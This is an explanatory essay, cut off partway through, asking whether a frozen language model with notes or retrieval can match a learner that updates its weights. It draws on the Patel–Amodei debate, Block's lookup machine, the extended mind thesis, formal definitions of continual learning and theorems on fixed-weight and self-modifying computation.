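# Can a language model with external memory do everything a learner that changes its own weights can do?

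## Fixed models, external memory and learning by changing weights

Continual learning is a machine-learning system's ability to keep learning from experience after its developers have released it. Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly lack this ability. A developer trains a model at great expense and then serves the same fixed copy to everyone. Many of these products can keep notes, however. The model writes a note in one conversation, and the surrounding software includes it in a later one. People who build and study these systems disagree about how much a fixed model can achieve with notes. If notes are enough, it could get better at a job over months, much as a new employee does. Otherwise, some of what is learned from experience has to be stored in the model itself.

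### Two ways to change what a model does

A language model takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of its probability on "Paris". To produce a longer reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The usual notation is

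$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far, $x_{t+1}$ is the next one, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, or parameters. These are the numbers inside the neural network, billions of them in a large model, and training sets them. Each weight controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. (Transformer is a news publication about AI. It shares its name with the network design that most language models use.)

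If the weights $\theta$ are fixed, the same text always gives the same probabilities, and the only randomness is in how the software picks a token. So to get different behaviour, one can change either the weights or the text. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that keeps its lessons in files, starts from the premise that a frozen model, one whose weights do not change while it is in use, can adapt only through its input.

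A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. This includes the user's request, the conversation so far and any files the software has added. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. Text outside the window affects the answer only if training has already left some trace of it in the weights.

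A language model produces each token in one forward pass, which is a single run through the network's layers. The layers work in sequence, so their number limits the serial depth of a pass, the number of computing steps that can follow one another. A model can do longer calculations by writing intermediate steps as text and reading them back.

During a pass, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token in each layer, a key and a value. For each later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses their values. Software saves the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again, and the cache grows with every token. Conversations differ inside the machine because each session has its own cache, although the weights are the same for every user.

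In-context learning is improvement on a task that comes from material in the context, without any change to the weights. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts an interview podcast about AI, gives the example of essays he sometimes writes with a language model, paragraph by paragraph. The model's suggestions for the first four paragraphs are bad. He then rewrites a paragraph from scratch and shows the model his version, after which it can make good suggestions for the next one. This improvement is lost when the session ends.

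### What one update to the weights does

Training works by gradient descent. The developer takes an example text and a measure of how badly the model predicts it, the loss $L$. For language models this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then every weight moves a little:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

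The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. The minus sign means that each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows how little one training step changes. The model gives the right token a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0$ the probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.693 and the gradient is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight from 0 to 0.05 and raises the probability to about 0.512. A real training run repeats the step a very large number of times on fresh batches of text.

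After the update, though, the model gives the right token a higher probability in every later session, with nothing extra in its context. The update also affects the model's responses to other text, because the same weights produce them. This helps when a lesson from one case carries over to similar ones, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new material.

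After release, updates of this kind stop. If a user tells a chatbot that it did a good job, its weights don't change, and Transformer points out that this helps prevent hostile users from teaching the model to be racist. Developers can still do fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new data, and release the result as a new version. A weight-updating learner would keep changing its weights in response to experience while in use. The broader term "self-modifying learner" also covers systems that change their own learning rule, for instance by choosing their own $\eta$ or loss. Weight changes need not come from gradient descent. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which an open model directly edited some of its 27 billion weights and, in the best case, raised its score on unseen maths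 problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

### One cycle of a memory system

Suppose a company with undocumented, fifteen-year-old billing software starts using a programming assistant built on a frozen model.

On Monday an engineer asks the assistant to add a discount for returning customers. The assistant reads the relevant files into its context, writes the code and runs a test, but the test invoice shows ten times the right amount. The engineer explains that the old ledger module stores amounts in tenths of a cent, while everything newer uses cents. The assistant corrects the code and, before the session ends, adds a line to a file: "Ledger amounts are in tenths of a cent; divide by ten before sending them to invoices." The file is an external memory, a store outside the model that the model can read and write and that remains after the session ends.

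Then the session ends. The software discards the context and the key-value cache, and the weights are exactly what they were on Monday morning.

On Thursday a different engineer asks for a refund feature. The new session starts empty. Before the model runs, a search program compares the request with the stored notes, finds the line about the ledger and copies it into the context, a step called retrieval. The model now computes $p_\theta(\text{code} \mid \text{note}, \text{request})$ instead of $p_\theta(\text{code} \mid \text{request})$, and the code it writes divides by ten without anyone having to explain the ledger again.

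Together, the frozen model, the file and the rules for reading and writing it form a memory system. The company could instead have fine-tuned the model over the weekend on the week's notes until it divided by ten without a note in its context. That would be consolidation, which means moving material from the context or the external memory into the weights.

*Memento-Skills* contains an equation for how behaviour depends on memory in a system of this kind:

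$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ an action, $M_t$ the memory at time $t$, and $c$ one item in it. The retrieval rule $\mu$ gives the probability of picking item $c$, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the frozen model's probability of taking action $a$ after reading $c$. As an invented example for the ledger case, suppose the model gets the units right 90% of the time after reading the ledger note and 20% of the time after reading any other note. If retrieval finds the ledger note in 30% of sessions, the success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. If it finds the note in 80% of sessions, the rate is 76%. The improvement comes entirely from better retrieval, since the model and the notes are the same in both cases.

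A system can write more to its memory than a line in a file. In *Memento-Skills*, the memory consists of "skills", which are folders of instructions, prompts and working code. The system goes through five steps with each task: observe, read, act, feedback, write. After a failure, a language model reviews the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its files. The system then tests the new version and restores the old one if the test fails. If a skill's success rate stays below a threshold over enough attempts, the system writes a new skill or rebuilds the old one on a different plan. Because its memory includes programs, the system as a whole can acquire procedures as well as facts.

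The judge that supplies the feedback has a reference answer to compare with, which the assistant at the billing company usually wouldn't have. Only the language model at the centre is frozen. The router, which chooses which skill to read, is also a trained model, so some of the improvement may come from weights elsewhere in the system.

A trained key-value cache also blurs the line between a note and a weight. A model normally builds the cache for a long document in one forward pass. *Cartridges* (2025), from Hazy Research at Stanford, presents a way to train a smaller cache by gradient descent, adjusting the stored keys and values while leaving the model unchanged. Software can load this cache from outside the model when needed, like a note, but gradient descent sets its values, as it does for weights.

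### The dispute over learning on the job

The ledger note is an easy case because one sentence holds everything the model needs in the next session. An engineer who has worked on the billing software for six months knows many things that nobody has put into words, such as which modules tend to break together or which ugly pieces of code are there for a reason.

Patel's 2025 post made this kind of knowledge central to a public argument. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and compared relying on notes to a way of teaching the saxophone in which one student tries to play, fails and goes home, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries from cold. He thought no set of instructions would ever be good enough. He also gave a software example. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shortens a long session to a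 summary, and afterwards it would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel put even odds on an AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a human by 2032.

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that this was a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed when the host of the Big Technology Podcast (2025) read him Patel's complaint that July. He said that language models would transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning, and that there was already some evidence it was easier than it looked. He saw no machine-learning obstacle to a context of 100 million words, which he estimated was roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, and thought this would fill many of the gaps but not all. He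 also mentioned methods that do update the weights. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026.

Part of this question is about what "learning" means. Transformer treats learning as a change of weights, so by that definition a model with a database of notes cannot learn from its mistakes. Amodei says that models learn within the context window even though their weights may stay the same. We can't tell from either usage what the assistant at the billing company will be able to do after six months.

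Some commentators doubt that continual learning needs a special solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling of existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models without it would still have a transformational impact, which is compatible with Patel's view about whole jobs. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* offers an analogy that supports the optimists. Engineers built aeroplanes with powerful engines and fixed wings without working out how to fly by flapping, and long contexts with good retrieval might likewise achieve what changing weights would.

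Patel and Amodei debated this question on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, with a codebase as their main example. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as an external memory, which other kinds of work lack. Amodei took this as support for his own view. He said an engineer may need six months to understand a codebase, whereas a model gets what it needs by reading the code into its context. (This is only partly true of the undocumented billing software, because the model can't read the reasons for the code.) Amodei described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of the learning people do on the job. He thought it might be enough when combined with the broad knowledge from training, and that lengthening contexts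 was an engineering problem.

The context length needed to hold months of experience depends heavily on how that experience is recorded. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates in *The huge potential implications of long context inference* that a million tokens of screenshots cover half an hour of work at most, and ten million cover about six hours. At that rate, six months of forty-hour weeks would take around 1.7 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times the context windows that companies now offer. If text and audio are enough, though, Epoch AI suggests that some 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience.

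In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel first sets out the optimists' case. New employees often take six months to become useful, and in-context learning keeps improving over longer and longer tasks. If six months of work fitted into the context window, the model would not have to store any of it in its weights. Patel doubts this case for two reasons. Laboratories train models on tasks they can attempt thousands of times in parallel, and he is unsure that skill at these will carry over to building a company or winning an election. He also objects that a key-value cache cannot keep growing as a system learns from more and more users. He argues that people compress what they learn, and that this helps them generalise.

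By August, Patel's position had hardened. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he returns to the saxophone example and imagines an endless queue of beginners who each read all the notes so far and add their own. He holds that no text they could write together would let the next beginner play well on the first try, and he expects the same of many workplace skills. The researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related argument about open-ended science, where a learner may need to learn a concept that nobody has had before.

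## What functional equivalence would require

Patel expects that notes will never replace practice, and Amodei expects long contexts to do most of what practice does. Deciding between them requires specifying what a system with notes would need to match. It might give the same answers as a learner that updates its weights but use a hundred times as much compute, or earn the same test scores but fail on everything outside the test.

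### Two learners in one form

Both systems have a part that experience changes, the state, and a part that stays as it is. Write $s_t$ for the state at time $t$. A request $x_t$ comes in and the system gives a response $y_t$. It then updates its state from the experience $e_t$, which consists of the request, the response and any feedback:

$$y_t \sim F(s_t, x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, e_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the response is a random draw, as when software picks a token. $F$ is the response rule, $U$ is the update rule, and neither changes.

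A weight-updating learner's state is its weights $\theta_t$, and $U$ is a training step. A memory system's state is its store $M_t$, and $U$ is whatever writes to it. $F$ retrieves some notes from the store and runs the frozen model on them together with the request. The frozen weights are therefore part of $F$, and also part of $U$ if the model writes its own notes. The billing assistant's state gained one line on Monday. $F$ was the same function on Thursday, but it produced different code because its first argument had changed. A self-modifying learner also fits this form if its state includes the settings of its learning rule.

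*Memento-Skills* also treats the current situation and the memory together as the state, so that what happens next depends only on this pair and the next action. The paper can therefore use results from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

A fair comparison also depends on what counts as part of the system. The frozen model alone keeps nothing after a session, so it can't match a learner over any longer period. The comparison only makes sense if the system includes the memory store and the rules for reading and writing to it. If an engineer writes the notes, however, she is part of the update rule, and a test that ignores this credits the software with her learning. *Memento-Skills* raises a similar problem within the software because its router is trained.

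*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts memory into four categories by where the state persists: the visible context, the model's internal activations, an external store, and weights that can still change after release. Text from a database still counts as external memory while it is in the prompt. A key-value cache saved to disk is still activation memory because only the original model can process it.

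A lesson kept in the state may not affect the output. The same paper describes "functional forgetting", in which an old note is still in the store but ranks too low in the search to reach the model. To measure what memory contributes, the paper proposes matched comparisons between a system with its accumulated memory and the same system after a reset.

### A store with three pairs of numbers

Suppose the store holds three pairs, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the next request is 10. A program that looks for an exact match finds nothing. One that takes the nearest stored number finds 3 and answers 6. A reader that uses all the pairs to infer that the second number is double the first answers 20.

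A weight-updating learner can use the same pairs. Suppose it answers $wx$, where $w$ is its only weight, and its loss is half the sum of its squared errors. The gradient is then $14w - 28$. If $w$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.05, the first three training steps change $w$ to 1.4, 1.82 and 1.946. The learner's answer to 10 goes from 0 to 14, 18.2 and 19.46, and approaches 20 with more steps.

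| System | Answer to 2 | Answer to 10 | Answer to 1 if the third pair becomes (3, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | 4 | none | 2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Reader that infers a rule | 4 | 20 | 2, if it treats the 7 as an exception |
| Fully fitted weight | 4 | 20 | about 2.21 |

All four systems answer 2 correctly, so a test using only stored questions could not distinguish them. On 10 the three memory systems disagree, although their stores are identical and only their readers differ. Whether a memory system matches the fitted weight therefore depends on both the reader and the contents of the store.

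The last column shows a difference that favors the store, where editing one entry leaves the others unchanged. For the learner, changing one pair moves the fitted weight to 31/14, which changes its answer to every question except zero, including questions it used to get right.

Storing the lesson in the weights doesn't guarantee the answer 20 either. The fitted model answers 20 because its builder chose the form $wx$, which permits only proportional rules. If the learner had a separate weight for each possible question, gradient descent would build a lookup table, setting three of the weights to 2, 4 and 6 and leaving the weight for 10 unchanged.

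The writing rule can reduce what the reader has to do. If the system writes "double the number" when it stores the third pair, a later reader only has to follow that instruction. But some readers can't use such a note, and better retrieval won't help them. *Memento-Skills* cites a theorem that, under certain conditions, an idealised version of its learning process converges to the optimal retrieval policy, meaning the best choice of what to read given how the frozen model responds to it. If the reader can only copy an answer from the item it retrieves, even optimal retrieval from the three original pairs still returns 2, 4 or 6.

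### Five grades of equivalence

The claim that a memory system is equivalent to a weight-updating learner could mean any of these:

1. Same outputs: for every possible history of requests and feedback, the two systems give the same response, or the same probabilities over responses.
2. Similar scores: they do about equally well on some chosen range of tasks, perhaps with different answers.
3. Same learning curve at equal cost: their scores also rise at the same rate, for the same number of examples and the same spending on computing and storage.
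4. Same generalisation: a given experience changes their behaviour on new cases in the same way, mistakes included.
5. Same internal organisation: what they have learned takes the same form inside them and combines with their other knowledge in the same way.

The list runs roughly from the easiest claim to establish to the hardest. Read literally, "same outputs" implies similar scores and the same generalisation, because "every possible history" includes every new case. It still comes first because it is easy to establish in theory. With unlimited time and storage, a fixed program could save the whole history and recompute a learner's updates at each request. The other four claims are about machines that would be practical to run.

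The rule-inferring reader and the fitted weight have similar scores on the original three pairs, but their learning curves differ. For an input of 10, the reader gives 20 as soon as it has seen the pairs, while the learner gives 14 after its first training step. Their total computation is harder to compare because the reader may owe its skill to an enormous training run before release. It also rereads the pairs for every request, whereas the fitted weight needs one multiplication. The two can also generalise differently. After the change to (3, 7), a reader that treats the 7 as an exception still gives 20 for an input of 10, while the fitted weight gives about 22.1. Their internal organisation differs too, since the learner permanently stores a number close to 2 and the reader works out the doubling again for each request.

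People in the public debate often make claims about different grades of equivalence. Amodei's prediction that models will transform the economy without continual learning requires good scores on valuable work, and it could be true even if the two kinds of system differed greatly in everything else. Patel's point that people compress what they learn, and generalise better as a result, is about new cases. Transformer's definition of learning as a change of weights concerns where the state is stored, so no test score could count against it. An employer probably wants something simpler than any of the five grades, a system that is at least as good as the alternative on work that includes new cases, at an affordable price. A memory system that outperformed the weight-updating learner would satisfy the employer even though the two systems were not equivalent.

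### The lookup-table machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds an hour's sensible conversation by lookup alone. A person could type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour, and Block imagines a team that goes through them all and stores those in which one party's replies make sense. When a judge types sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. The stored strings cover everything the judge could type in the hour, so the machine always has a sensible reply.

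Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers, who thought of each pun in advance. If engineers instead gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he thinks its intelligence would be its own.

In the notation above, the machine's state is the conversation so far, $U$ adds the latest sentence, and $F$ is the search through the tape. The machine even appears to learn, because the tape includes conversations in which the judge explains that the ledger is in tenths of a cent, asks about it ten minutes later, and gets the right answer. If the team predicted all of Aunt Bertha's replies correctly, the machine's outputs would match hers in any conversation of up to an hour.

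Block's machine would need a tape too large to build. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{2000}$ possible sequences of 500 words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The tape would be too large even if only a tiny fraction of the sequences made sense. The machine's internal organisation is also wrong, and this is the failure Block cares about. He holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, although he accepts that very different kinds of processing could qualify. He gives the example of Martians who behave as we do but have a different psychology, and says it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence.

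*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects the argument and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. Another objection, which again concerns where to draw the system boundary, is that the search program is the wrong thing to compare with a person because nearly everything that matters is in the table.

Block's machine shows that equal outputs over a limited period are compatible with almost any internal organisation. It doesn't justify dismissing memory systems as mere lookup, because it combines a trivial reader with an impossibly large store, whereas the billing assistant has a very capable reader and a short file. The ledger note does not contain the refund code that the assistant later writes.

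### The notebook user and the patient who learned to trace a star

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a mind can include things outside the head. They compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Their principle is that a process outside the head is cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head.

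Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook has the wrong address for the museum, so he walks to 51st Street. Two companies that run the same frozen model with different notes are like Otto and Twin Otto. Asking what "the model" knows about the ledger ignores the notes, which are part of each system.

Clark and Chalmers count a notebook as part of its owner's mind only under conditions like Otto's. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook, can easily get at the information, trusts it automatically, and endorsed it when he wrote it down. They are less sure that the last condition is necessary. The billing assistant meets these conditions only if its search program is good. If it finds the ledger note in 30% of sessions, it doesn't meet them, because it usually acts without the note.

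Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, agree that the skull is not a boundary in itself, but reject the conclusion about Otto. They hold that the processes in brains in fact differ so much from those in tools that no known case of human tool use extends cognition outside the head. They also object that their opponents identify cognition by the behaviour it produces, a standard that gigantic lookup tables might meet. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they argue that their opponents commit the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer from a close causal link between two things that one is part of the other. For example, a nerve drives a muscle without being part of it. They propose that cognitive states need content of their own, whereas ink on paper has meaning only by convention. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*,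 defends the extended mind against them.

Much of this dispute makes no difference to an employer, since both sides agree that Otto reaches the museum with his notebook and would probably get lost without it. Adams and Aizawa's objection has some force as a point about how a system is organised, because a note and a trained weight are different kinds of thing and a system uses them differently. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Inga's memory has a faster connection to the rest of her mind than Otto's notebook has to his. They reply that a slow connection doesn't stop something from being a belief. That seems right about beliefs, but the speed of the connection would matter a great deal when comparing learning curves at equal cost.

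The case of Henry Molaison, known to scientists as H.M., involves a skill that is harder to write down than a museum address. In 1953 a surgeon treated Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of both medial temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which most people find awkward at first. He improved over three days of practice and kept the improvement from one day to the next, although he never remembered having done the task before.

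Experience changed some part of Molaison's state that he could not consult or describe. A language model with external memory is nearly the reverse, because it keeps a record of what happened that anybody can read, while the model itself stays the same. Molaison's case also shows how much a claim that two learners score similarly depends on the tasks used. His learning would have looked normal on a mirror-tracing test, but asking him what he had done the day before would have suggested that he couldn't learn at all.

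Mirror tracing amounts to reversing one axis, so a machine that controls its pen by coordinates would need only a note containing one line of code to do it on the first try. A person who reads "your hand will seem to go the wrong way" still has to practise, so Patel's claim about the saxophone, that such skills can't be stored in notes, may well be true for human readers. The mirror-tracing case shows that people can learn without relying on records they can recall, but it doesn't show what a different reader could do with a record.

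### Whether an agent counts as learning

So far the word "learner" has gone undefined. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, supply a formal definition in which weights have no special place. They define an agent as a function from histories to actions:

$$\lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

A history in $\mathcal{H}$ is the sequence of the agent's past actions and observations, and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of probability distributions over the available actions. In this framework, two systems that produce the same distribution over actions for every history are the same agent, whether the history affects them through notes or through weights.

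The next step is to choose a set of agents as a reference, which they call a basis. One example is a particular neural network, where each setting of its weights is one member of the basis. A learning rule $\sigma$ looks at the history so far and picks a member. The basis generates an agent $\lambda$ if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour:

$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that can occur}$$

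A basis is a set of fixed behaviours. It generates an agent if the agent always acts as the member picked at that moment would act. The agent reaches the basis if, after some history that can occur, it behaves like a single member forever. An agent is a continual learning agent relative to a basis if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which reuses these definitions, describes an agent as stopping learning when it permanently adopts one of the fixed base behaviours.

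Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. If each member of the basis is the frozen model with one fixed file of notes, the billing assistant keeps moving from member to member as long as new notes keep changing what it does, so it is a continual learner. If the basis instead contains the whole memory system as one member, including its rules for writing and reading, the assistant has matched that member since its first day and isn't a continual learner. A network that trains itself by gradient descent can be reclassified in the same way, because it too is a fixed function from histories to actions. Anyone who says that a memory system "doesn't really learn" because its rules are fixed therefore has to say the same about the network.

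Abel and colleagues argue that this doesn't make their definition empty, because in practice the available computing power and memory limit which sets of behaviours a designer can sensibly choose. They also conjecture that any definition involving terms like "learning" and "convergence" will rest on some arbitrary reference.

Their experiment shows how much the choice can matter. An agent moves around a grid whose walls and rewards follow one of ten layouts, and at each step the layout has a 0.001 probability of switching without warning. One version of the agent keeps learning at a constant rate, and the other gradually reduces its learning rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average. The basis here consists of policies that depend only on the agent's current position. A fixed policy that also took recent history as input could identify the active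 layout and act accordingly. In-context learning in a frozen model works this way.

The definition has some odd consequences. In the example with three pairs, suppose the same pairs keep arriving and the basis contains one member for each value of $w$. In exact arithmetic, the weight approaches 2 but never equals it, so the learner never reaches the basis and never stops learning. If being within 0.01 is enough, it stops after five steps. (The paper mentions approximate versions of this sort.) An agent that strictly alternates between two actions and ignores its observations also qualifies as a continual learning agent, relative to a basis of "always do the one" and "always do the other", because it never settles on either. The definition therefore does not require improvement. The paper also proves that whether an agent reaches a basis is undecidable, so no general procedure can check whether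 an agent meets the definition.

Some writers on AI safety use a much looser definition, which counts an agent as a continual learner if its weights, context, stored notes, tools or the program that calls the model are persistently updated while it is in use. They treat how well it learns, including how efficiently it learns and how much it forgets, as a separate matter of degree. This definition is closer to how engineers talk and doesn't require choosing a basis. But it also counts an agent that keeps notes it never rereads, even though those notes will never affect its behaviour. The billing assistant became a continual learner under the looser definition on Monday, when it wrote down the line about the ledger. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, with fixed files of notes as the basis, it remains one only if its behaviour never stops changing.

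## The argument that a fixed program can simulate any learner

There is a short argument that a frozen model with a memory can match any weight-updating learner, provided that matching means giving the same outputs and that time and storage are free. It rests on three premises:

1. Every learning algorithm is a computation.
2. A fixed universal machine with enough memory can carry out any computation.
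3. A frozen language model that can write to a memory and read from it is such a machine.

If all three are true, the frozen model can compute the learner's updates itself. It stores the learner's weights as data in the memory and uses them to calculate what the learner would have answered.

Suppose the learner has weights $\theta_t$, a response rule $F_L$ and an update rule $U_L$. A universal machine $V$ takes a written description of a program, together with an input, and returns whatever that program would return. If $\langle F_L \rangle$ stands for the description of $F_L$, the simulation is

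$$y_t \sim V(\langle F_L \rangle, \theta_t, x_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = V(\langle U_L \rangle, \theta_t, e_t)$$

The memory holds the two descriptions and the current $\theta_t$, while $V$ never changes. If the stored weights equal the learner's at one moment, both systems give each response with the same probability and have the same next weights, so they continue to match as long as they get the same experience. The argument also covers self-modifying learners, because $\langle U_L \rangle$ is in the memory, where an update can overwrite it.

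The first premise is hard to deny for anything that runs on a digital computer. A training step multiplies and adds numbers with finitely many digits, and if the learner makes random choices, the simulator can draw random numbers too. Analogue hardware is a possible exception, but none of the learners in the current dispute uses it. Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, hope eventually to build analogue networks that can compute things no Turing machine can, though they expect noise to limit the precision.

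### Programs that rewrite themselves

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. The rules use the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that other machine. This establishes the second premise in principle.

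But a learner that updates its weights seems more powerful than a fixed program, because it resembles a program that rewrites its own instructions as it runs. *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages* (Elgot and Robinson, 1964) showed that, for one class of instructions, programs are strictly more powerful if they can change the addresses inside their own instructions.

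*Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) explains the source of this extra power. An instruction such as "add the contents of register 7" names the same register every time, so a finite program with only such instructions can reach only finitely many registers. A self-modifying program avoids this limit by writing a new address into an instruction before executing it. A fixed program can also avoid it if the machine has indirect addressing, which allows instructions such as "add the contents of the register whose number is in register 7".

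Cook and Reckhow prove that a fixed program with indirect addressing can do whatever a self-modifying one can, and that the running times differ by at most a constant factor. Their fixed program is an interpreter that keeps the whole self-modifying program in an array and fetches and carries out its instructions one at a time. When the simulated program rewrites itself, the interpreter changes an entry in the array, but its own code stays the same. In the other direction, the self-modifying machine can simulate each instruction of the fixed one with at most six of its own.

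Memory systems have a similar requirement in practice. A frozen model needs to be able to choose which entry to read next as it works, and then read it. If the search program supplies the three notes most similar to the user's request and the model cannot retrieve any others, the system lacks something like indirect addressing, and the model cannot use much of what is stored.

The second premise also needs the words "enough memory." *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972), a report from the University of British Columbia, gives a procedure for converting an abstract flowchart with steps that alter the flowchart itself into an equivalent fixed one. Certain programs that grow as they run have no such equivalent. This is roughly what one would expect, because a chart that only rearranges a finite set of parts has finitely many versions, and one large chart can include them all. A program that keeps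 growing has no such limit, so a fixed program needs expanding memory to simulate it.

### Networks that learn with fixed weights

Cotter and Conwell proved a version of this result for neural networks in 1991, called the fixed-weight learning theorem. As Younger and Redd state it, for any network that learns by changing its weights, together with its learning algorithm, there is an equivalent network with fixed weights that can learn every mapping the original can learn.

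The fixed-weight network has to be recurrent, which means that some of its signals feed back as inputs to later steps, even if the original network was not. Its weights can't store what it learns from one example, so these signals have to carry that information to the next. A single forward pass of a language model has no such loop, but writing tokens and reading them back creates one, and so does using an external memory.

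The theorem shows that the network exists but gives no method for building it. Younger and Redd built some small ones on an optical test bench. Their network PlanTran has to learn the function of a single artificial neuron with one unknown weight between −4 and 4. Its 29 neurons and 100 fixed connections carry out backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. After an average of 13 steps, its outputs were close to correct, about as fast as ordinary training with changing weights. PlanTran used 100 fixed weights to replace one changeable weight, though the ratio would probably be different for a larger task. Younger and Redd say that a fixed-weight network is usually larger than one with changing weights because it contains its own learning algorithm.

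The theorem's relevance in practice is less clear. Sixteen years later, Tyukin, Prokhorov and van Leeuwen (2007) wrote in *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks* that they knew of no formal proof that the commonly used kinds of recurrent network can adapt to changing signals with fixed weights. They proved this for one task, in which the network must identify a signal and an unknown number that shapes it, provided the noise is low enough.

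Their first design adjusted its estimate at a speed proportional to its error, so it stopped when the error was small enough. This works if the network follows the equations exactly, but a real network only approximates them, and in this design a tiny deviation could completely change the long-run behaviour. They therefore made the estimate keep moving slowly even at zero error. The revised network periodically comes close to the right answer and can stay there for as long as the designer likes, though not forever. A simulated learner can evidently fail because of small inaccuracies even if the exact version would succeed.

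Engineers can also train a fixed-weight learner instead of designing it by hand. *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent network that was first trained on three sine waves, with periods of 10, 15 and 20. The researchers then fixed all its weights, gave it a wave with a new period as the target, and fed it the difference between its output and that target. The network soon produced the new wave and continued after they removed the error signal. An internal signal, held at its recent average, indicated which wave to produce. On a harder task with more complicated periodic signals, networks of 3,000 neurons learned close to 90% of the targets.

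The network could learn new periods inside the range it had trained on and slightly beyond it. This is much less than the 1991 theorem's guarantee of a fixed network that can learn whatever the original could. A trained fixed-weight learner, such as a real language model, has only the learning abilities its training gave it, and these may be narrower than those of gradient descent.

### A language model as the processor

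*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) directly supports the third premise, that a frozen language model with a memory is a universal machine. Schuurmans first explains that a language model that always picks the most probable token and reads a bounded amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, so there are computations it cannot do for inputs of every length. He then adds a memory to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B and shows that the model can run a universal Turing machine with its weights unchanged.

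The machine is $U_{15,2}$, one of the smallest universal Turing machines known. It has 15 states, labelled A to O, and its tape uses only the symbols 0 and 1.

The memory is a dictionary in the programming sense, a list of names with a value for each. Each numbered tape cell is an entry. The entry `i` gives the position of the head, and `op` contains the prompt to use next. The dictionary also has one prompt for each of the 15 states and a "boot" prompt with about a dozen worked examples of setting variables and following if-then statements.

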